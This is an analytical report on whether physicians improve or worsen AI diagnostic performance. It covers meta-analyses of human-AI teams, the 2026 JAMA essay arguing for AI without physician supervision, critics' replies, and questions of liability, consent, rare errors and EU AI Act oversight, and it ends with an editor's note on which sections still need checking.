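Each experiment described so far tested one or a few tasks, so none can show how often a person using an AI does worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many tested several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons.

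The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality. The researchers therefore converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*, which, apart from a small correction for sample size, is

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

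| Experiments | Baseline | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People better than the AI | People alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | AI alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI better than people | People alone | +0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

The first two rows show that, on average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did not beat the better of the two working alone. That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, people improved a lot with its help and still did much worse than the AI alone.

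The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnostic experiments, the pair did worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (−0.27). On open-ended tasks, such as writing a text or creating an image, the pair did slightly better than either alone (+0.19), though the confidence interval includes zero.

### Why it matters who is better

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment by Cabrera's group, which used the same display for several tasks and an AI that was equally accurate on each.

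| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But some of the difference would arise even if both groups judged this equally well. Suppose that each answer is yes or no, and that people and the AI make mistakes independently. A person and the AI would then disagree on about 477 of 1,000 hotel reviews, and the person would be right in 31% of those disagreements. They would disagree on about 357 of 1,000 bird photographs, and the person would be right in 61% of those. Someone who overrode the AI in randomly chosen disagreements would therefore be less accurate than the AI on hotel reviews and more accurate on birds.

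### Explanations and confidence displays

In many of the experiments, researchers tried to help people judge the AI's advice by showing an explanation or the AI's confidence. Neither made a significant difference on average, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving this line of work less emphasis.

That advice may go too far. An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions, like those of the written explanations in the skin experiment with lay people. The comparison is also partly between separate experiments, which differed in many ways besides their displays. It seems fair to conclude that adding an explanation doesn't reliably fix the problem, but not that the way the AI's advice is shown makes no difference.

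The researchers would rather see more work on dividing tasks between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments decided in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would each do. Those three showed an average gain of 0.22 over whichever of the two did better alone, but the confidence interval, −0.42 to 0.87, includes zero.

### How far the average can be trusted

The results varied widely. Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with the better of the two working alone, and they estimate that about 98% of the variation in those comparisons came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance in which people were sampled. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular program will perform at a particular hospital.

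The experiments also end in June 2023, only a few months after the release of GPT-4. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, so few experiments can have tested the kind of extended conversation a physician can now have with a chatbot. Most of the experiments were not medical. At least 20 of the 106 were medical, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Participants in the rest included students and paid online workers, who may handle advice differently from doctors.

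Comparing the pair with the better of two measured scores also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. Suppose that people alone, the AI alone and the pair are all truly right 75% of the time, and that chance typically moves each measured score by about 3 points. The higher of the first two scores will average about 76.7%, because the baseline is whichever one had better luck, so the pair will seem to fall about 1.7 points short on average. This bias is largest when people and the AI are closely matched, so it probably explains little of the −0.54, which comes from experiments where the AI was ahead.

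The AI's own score can also be imprecise. Some experiments used as few as 15 images, and an AI that is generally right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100% on so few. The weights in the meta-analysis don't account for this. Researchers can also set the AI's score by choosing the cases, as they did in the skin experiment with lay people, so whether an AI counts as better than people depends partly on their choice.

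Published experiments may exaggerate how much AI helps people. Vaccaro and colleagues found statistical signs that experiments were more likely to be published if people did better with the AI than without it. They found no such signs for the comparison between the pair and whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Leaving out any single paper hardly changed the pair's shortfall in that comparison.

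### Reviews of medical studies

There is much less medical evidence on chatbots. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model, and found only ten that met its criteria. Only two of them could be combined on diagnostic accuracy. Together they suggest that clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, so the result is compatible with the model making clinicians either much less accurate or much more accurate.

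Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together gave a clearer average gain of 4.9 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 9.1. But Wang and colleagues calculated that the result of a new, similar study would probably fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. That range is so wide because two studies give little information about how much such studies differ. The language models didn't save time overall. They improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26% to 36% of the documents contained or introduced factual errors, depending on how the studies counted them. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using it did not consistently do better than the AI did.

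In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals, to learn what makes AI assistance succeed or fail.

| Question | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Do experts or non-experts gain more in accuracy? | Similar gains in 9, non-experts more in 6, experts more in 2 |
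| Do explanations improve accuracy? | Yes in 5, no effect in 6, worse in 2 |
| Does wrong advice lower accuracy? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

These counts give a small study the same weight as a large one, and a study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Still, the counts fit the individual experiments, in which wrong advice lowered accuracy much more reliably than any explanation improved it. Experts tended to trust the AI less, which protected them from some bad advice but also made them reject good advice.

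Only two of the 45 studies took place in real practice, three used a language model, and one followed clinicians' decisions over time. In twelve, the researchers made up the AI's advice. Jackson and colleagues also cite hospital trials in which clinicians rejected an AI's recommendation when it conflicted with their own judgment, so patients did no better.

A larger medical meta-analysis, by Liu and colleagues, covered 52 studies. As *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises it, AI generally helped clinicians, but complementarity was less common than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies up to October 2025. Most of those studies reported benefits from human–AI teams, but few measured what happened to patients.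 The two reviews' findings are compatible, because a team can do better than the clinician alone (augmentation) without also doing better than the AI alone (complementarity).

### The argument in *JAMA*

In August 2026, four authors used this kind of evidence to argue that physicians should stop supervising AI at some tasks. Their essay appeared in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. They are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a web page of Vinod Khosla's investment firm, reproduces the opening. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

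- AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease.
- Where AI is consistently better than physicians, adding a physician to correct it makes the results worse.
- AI will keep improving, while physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
- AI alone will therefore probably give better care at these tasks than physicians, with or without AI.

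The authors predict that such systems will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

Two of the authors could profit from AI that works without a physician. Medical Economics reports that Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and Curai Health, and that Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. Curai treats patients online with AI and keeps a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*. These interests are a good reason to check how each comparison was made, though they don't make the argument wrong.

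### Whether AI is better at the five tasks

The essay's evidence on gathering information comes from 159 simulated consultations in which Google's AMIE and primary care physicians interviewed actors playing patients. Physicians who judged the conversations rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the primary care physicians. For drawing out the patient's medical history, the figures were 85% and 50%.

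For diagnosis, the essay cites OpenAI's o3 model, which ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. The table lists these tests with two others from 2026.

| AI and test | AI's diagnosis right | Physicians' diagnosis right | Where the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, 159 consultations | 78% | 66% | Actors, by text chat |
| o3, complex cases | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 | Written cases |
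| MIRA, 311 emergency cases | 87.8% | 78.1% | Hospital records, with an AI playing the patient |
| o1-preview, 76 emergency cases | 67% | 55% and 50% | Notes on real patients |

The diagnostic figures for AMIE come from *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary that lists the main limitation of each of eight such studies. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes MIRA, a German system that can order tests and prescribe drugs in a simulated hospital record. The emergency results come from Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?*.

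The AI consistently does better than physicians in these tests, but most of the tests suit it. Physicians rarely take a history by typing, so the AMIE comparison may partly measure how well they use text chat. Written cases contain enough clues to reach the answer. The test with 76 emergency patients is the closest of the four to ordinary work because the AI received the notes staff wrote when the patients arrived. Even there, the AI read only text, not scans, and its lead over the better of the two physicians was nine patients.

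In some comparisons, the physicians also lacked help they would normally have. The essay cites an AI system from Microsoft that reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, at a lower cost. Those physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so their results are a poor measure of ordinary care without AI, especially for rare diseases, which physicians would normally look up. The result shows that the AI knows a great deal, but not how much better a hospital would do with the AI than with its present staff.

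One of the essay's examples did involve treating real patients. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. This is useful evidence for automating that task. But the AI could speak to patients far more often than they could see a physician, so the difference may come from frequent contact rather than better judgment, and daily phone calls from a nurse might have achieved much of the same improvement.

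John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objects that many of the studies were simulations without blinding and that not all of them support the thesis, as TecnoAndroid reports. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated consultations, and that a few recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI, including on cases with atypical features. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the prediction concerns the next four years. This is a fair defence of the forecast, but it doesn't support the claim that AI already equals or outperforms physicians at all five tasks.

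### Whether patients can talk to the AI directly

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, accepts more of the argument than most critics. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he agrees that AI will often outperform physicians when it receives a curated set of facts, and that physicians may then get in its way. But he had earlier cited the Oxford trial, in which members of the public did badly with chatbots, as a sign that patients don't know which facts matter.

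Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the trial's participants were describing somebody else's illness. They argue that a person having the worst headache of their life would say so, and would confirm it when the AI asked. But a real patient might still leave out a detail such as the sudden onset. SymptomAI is a better answer to Wachter because its interviewing versions ask for such details. Wachter himself now expects AI to learn to put together an accurate account of a messy case.

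### Whether a physician makes a better AI worse

The second premise rests mainly on the −0.54 from Vaccaro and colleagues and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, apparently the one by Liu and colleagues. Other results support it, including a study by McDuff and colleagues of 302 difficult cases, which *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also lists. In that study, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top ten 44.4% of the time without an AI and 51.7% with one, while the AI alone did so 59.1% of the time.

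Emanuel and Baker-Butler put more weight on a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. The physician then saw the patient, with access to the AI's recommendations, and made their own, which were worse than the AI's. Unlike in the vignette trials, the AI gathered the facts from patients, and the physicians could then learn more from them. But some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, in which case the study partly compares the AI with unassisted physicians. The study also measured only the quality of the recommendations, not whether patients recovered.

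The evidence supports the claim that when a person sees a more accurate AI's advice and has the final say, the pair is usually less accurate than the AI alone. It doesn't show that every way of involving a physician lowers accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, people improved on a more accurate AI's results when they decided only the statements on which the AI had low confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues say that combining people and AI isn't a bad idea, and they call for better ways of doing it.

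According to the essay, one reason physicians make AI worse is algorithm aversion, which about 75% of studies on the subject have found and which is strongest among experts. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did give the AI too little weight, but doctors in other experiments accepted much of the wrong advice they received, so aversion can be only part of the explanation.

Chess is the essay's other precedent. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017, according to the essay, computers alone were better than the best teams of people and computers. This shows that people may improve a machine's results only for a time. But both chess players see the whole board, whereas a physician may notice something in the room that never reaches the AI. The analogy becomes stronger as AI systems gain access to the records, images and conversations that physicians use.

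### What lost skill implies

The Polish colonoscopy study is cited as evidence for the third premise, though later studies in Norway and Japan found no lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors. Even if physicians do lose skill, that isn't clearly a reason to remove them. A less skilled physician corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes, which weakens the case for supervision, but handing the task over completely would leave physicians with no practice. Nobody could then take over when the AI failed, or easily tell that it had. A hospital that expects to need human backup could respond to deskilling by making sure its physicians keep some practice. Without that backup, it would have to be very sure of its AI.

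### From better answers to better care

The argument for AI without a physician draws a conclusion about care from evidence that is mostly about answers. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* compares this with earlier efforts to improve healthcare quality. Hospitals measured processes, such as whether staff followed a guideline, because these were easier to measure than patients' health. Some of the processes turned out to have little effect on health.

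Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics. Clinicians with support from a language model documented diagnoses and treatment plans better than clinicians without it, but their patients' treatment failed about as often. The trial is good evidence that better processes don't guarantee better outcomes, but weaker evidence against AI alone, because clinicians still made the decisions. The result would also fit the essay's argument if the clinicians failed to act on good advice. Only a trial that also included patients treated by the AI alone could settle this. Ranji calls for real-world comparisons that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience.

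Wachter objects that physicians do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them with doormen. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but expensive buildings still employ them because they also accept parcels and listen to residents' complaints. Similarly, a physician may deliver a grim prognosis or help a patient decide what matters most to them.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, while physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That number is a measure of the room for improvement, not of how many of those patients an AI would have diagnosed correctly. But a doorman could do his other work without opening the door, and a physician could likewise explain a diagnosis and discuss the options without having the power to change an AI's answer. Wachter's point is therefore more a reason to keep physicians in medicine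 than a reason to let them overrule a better diagnostician.

The American Medical Association goes further and insists that physicians must stay in the loop. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room, and says there is more to medicine than performing a diagnostic test. He is probably right about what many patients want today, but neither remark shows that patients would be safer with a physician checking the AI. The association represents physicians, whose work is at stake, so it has an interest in the answer, as the Khoslas do.

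### Responsibility, consent and rare errors

However accurate an AI is, a patient it harms needs someone to explain what happened and pay compensation. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the inability to bear responsibility among AI's weaknesses. Epocrates points out that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability rules assume a person is supervising.

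The party accountable for an AI's decisions doesn't have to be a physician who approves each one. A hospital or manufacturer could accept liability, as a manufacturer does for a faulty device. Making a physician responsible for thousands of AI decisions they have no time to check would give patients someone to blame without making them safer.

Replacing physicians with AI also raises the question of consent. Some patients may prefer a physician even after learning that the AI is more accurate, while others may prefer the AI because it is available sooner. Patients can make that choice only if they know whether a physician or an AI is making the decisions and how the two compare. If a hospital replaced physicians based only on an accuracy study, it would be making the choice for its patients.

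Rare, severe errors are partly a matter of accuracy, but they are hard to see in an average. A referee who reviewed an early version of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper objected that hospitals insist on human supervision mainly because they worry about unusual cases (*Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour). The researchers later accepted that it may be worth including people who reduce the number of rare, severe errors, even if they lower average accuracy.

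An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that an ordinary error does one unit of harm and a severe error does 100.

| | Errors in 1,000 cases | Severe errors among them | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 50 | 2 | 248 |
| Physician with AI | 80 | 1 | 179 |

In this example, the physician makes decisions less accurate than the AI's alone but spares patients harm. That assumes physicians catch severe errors more often than they cause them, which would need evidence. In the trial of GPT-4 for management decisions, the rate of severe potential harm was about the same for physicians with and without the chatbot, and the researchers didn't report it for the chatbot alone.

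Most experiments are far too small to detect rare, severe errors. If an AI makes a severe error once in 1,000 cases, researchers need about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They can look for such errors more directly by asking specialists to rate the possible harm of each recommendation. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes one such test, NOHARM, which used 100 real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Across 31 language models, the responses could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's results on other medical tests predicted its safety only moderately well, so a high diagnostic score isn't enough to show that an AI is safe to use alone.

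### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The degree of oversight required depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article does not itself require a physician to approve every decision, though other laws, such as those on who may prescribe drugs, can still require a physician.

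In the EU, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028 and those for other high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

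Studies have to test whether this kind of oversight protects patients. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends comparing physicians who use AI with physicians who don't, partly because this matches the legal requirement for oversight. But lawmakers deciding how much oversight to require would also need results for the AI alone.

Researchers face the same problem when they ask human raters to check an AI's output, for instance to find false statements or choose which answers to train it on. Raters with the final say can be less accurate than the model they are checking, as in the fact-checking experiment, and the risk grows as models improve. Giving raters an AI assistant may help, but they then have to judge when the assistant is wrong.

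<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: none of the pages supplied covers the EU AI Act or research on human raters. The account of Article 14, the conditions under which a medical device counts as high-risk, and the assignment of the August 2028 date to medical devices come from general knowledge and should be checked against the amended text of the Act. The two postponed dates come from the background summary, which credits the National Law Review. The paragraph on raters relies on the fact-checking experiment already in the report; the study of raters named in the research notes was not opened. The full text of the JAMA essay was not available, so its evidence is told from its published opening, news coverage and the authors' reply to Wachter. -->
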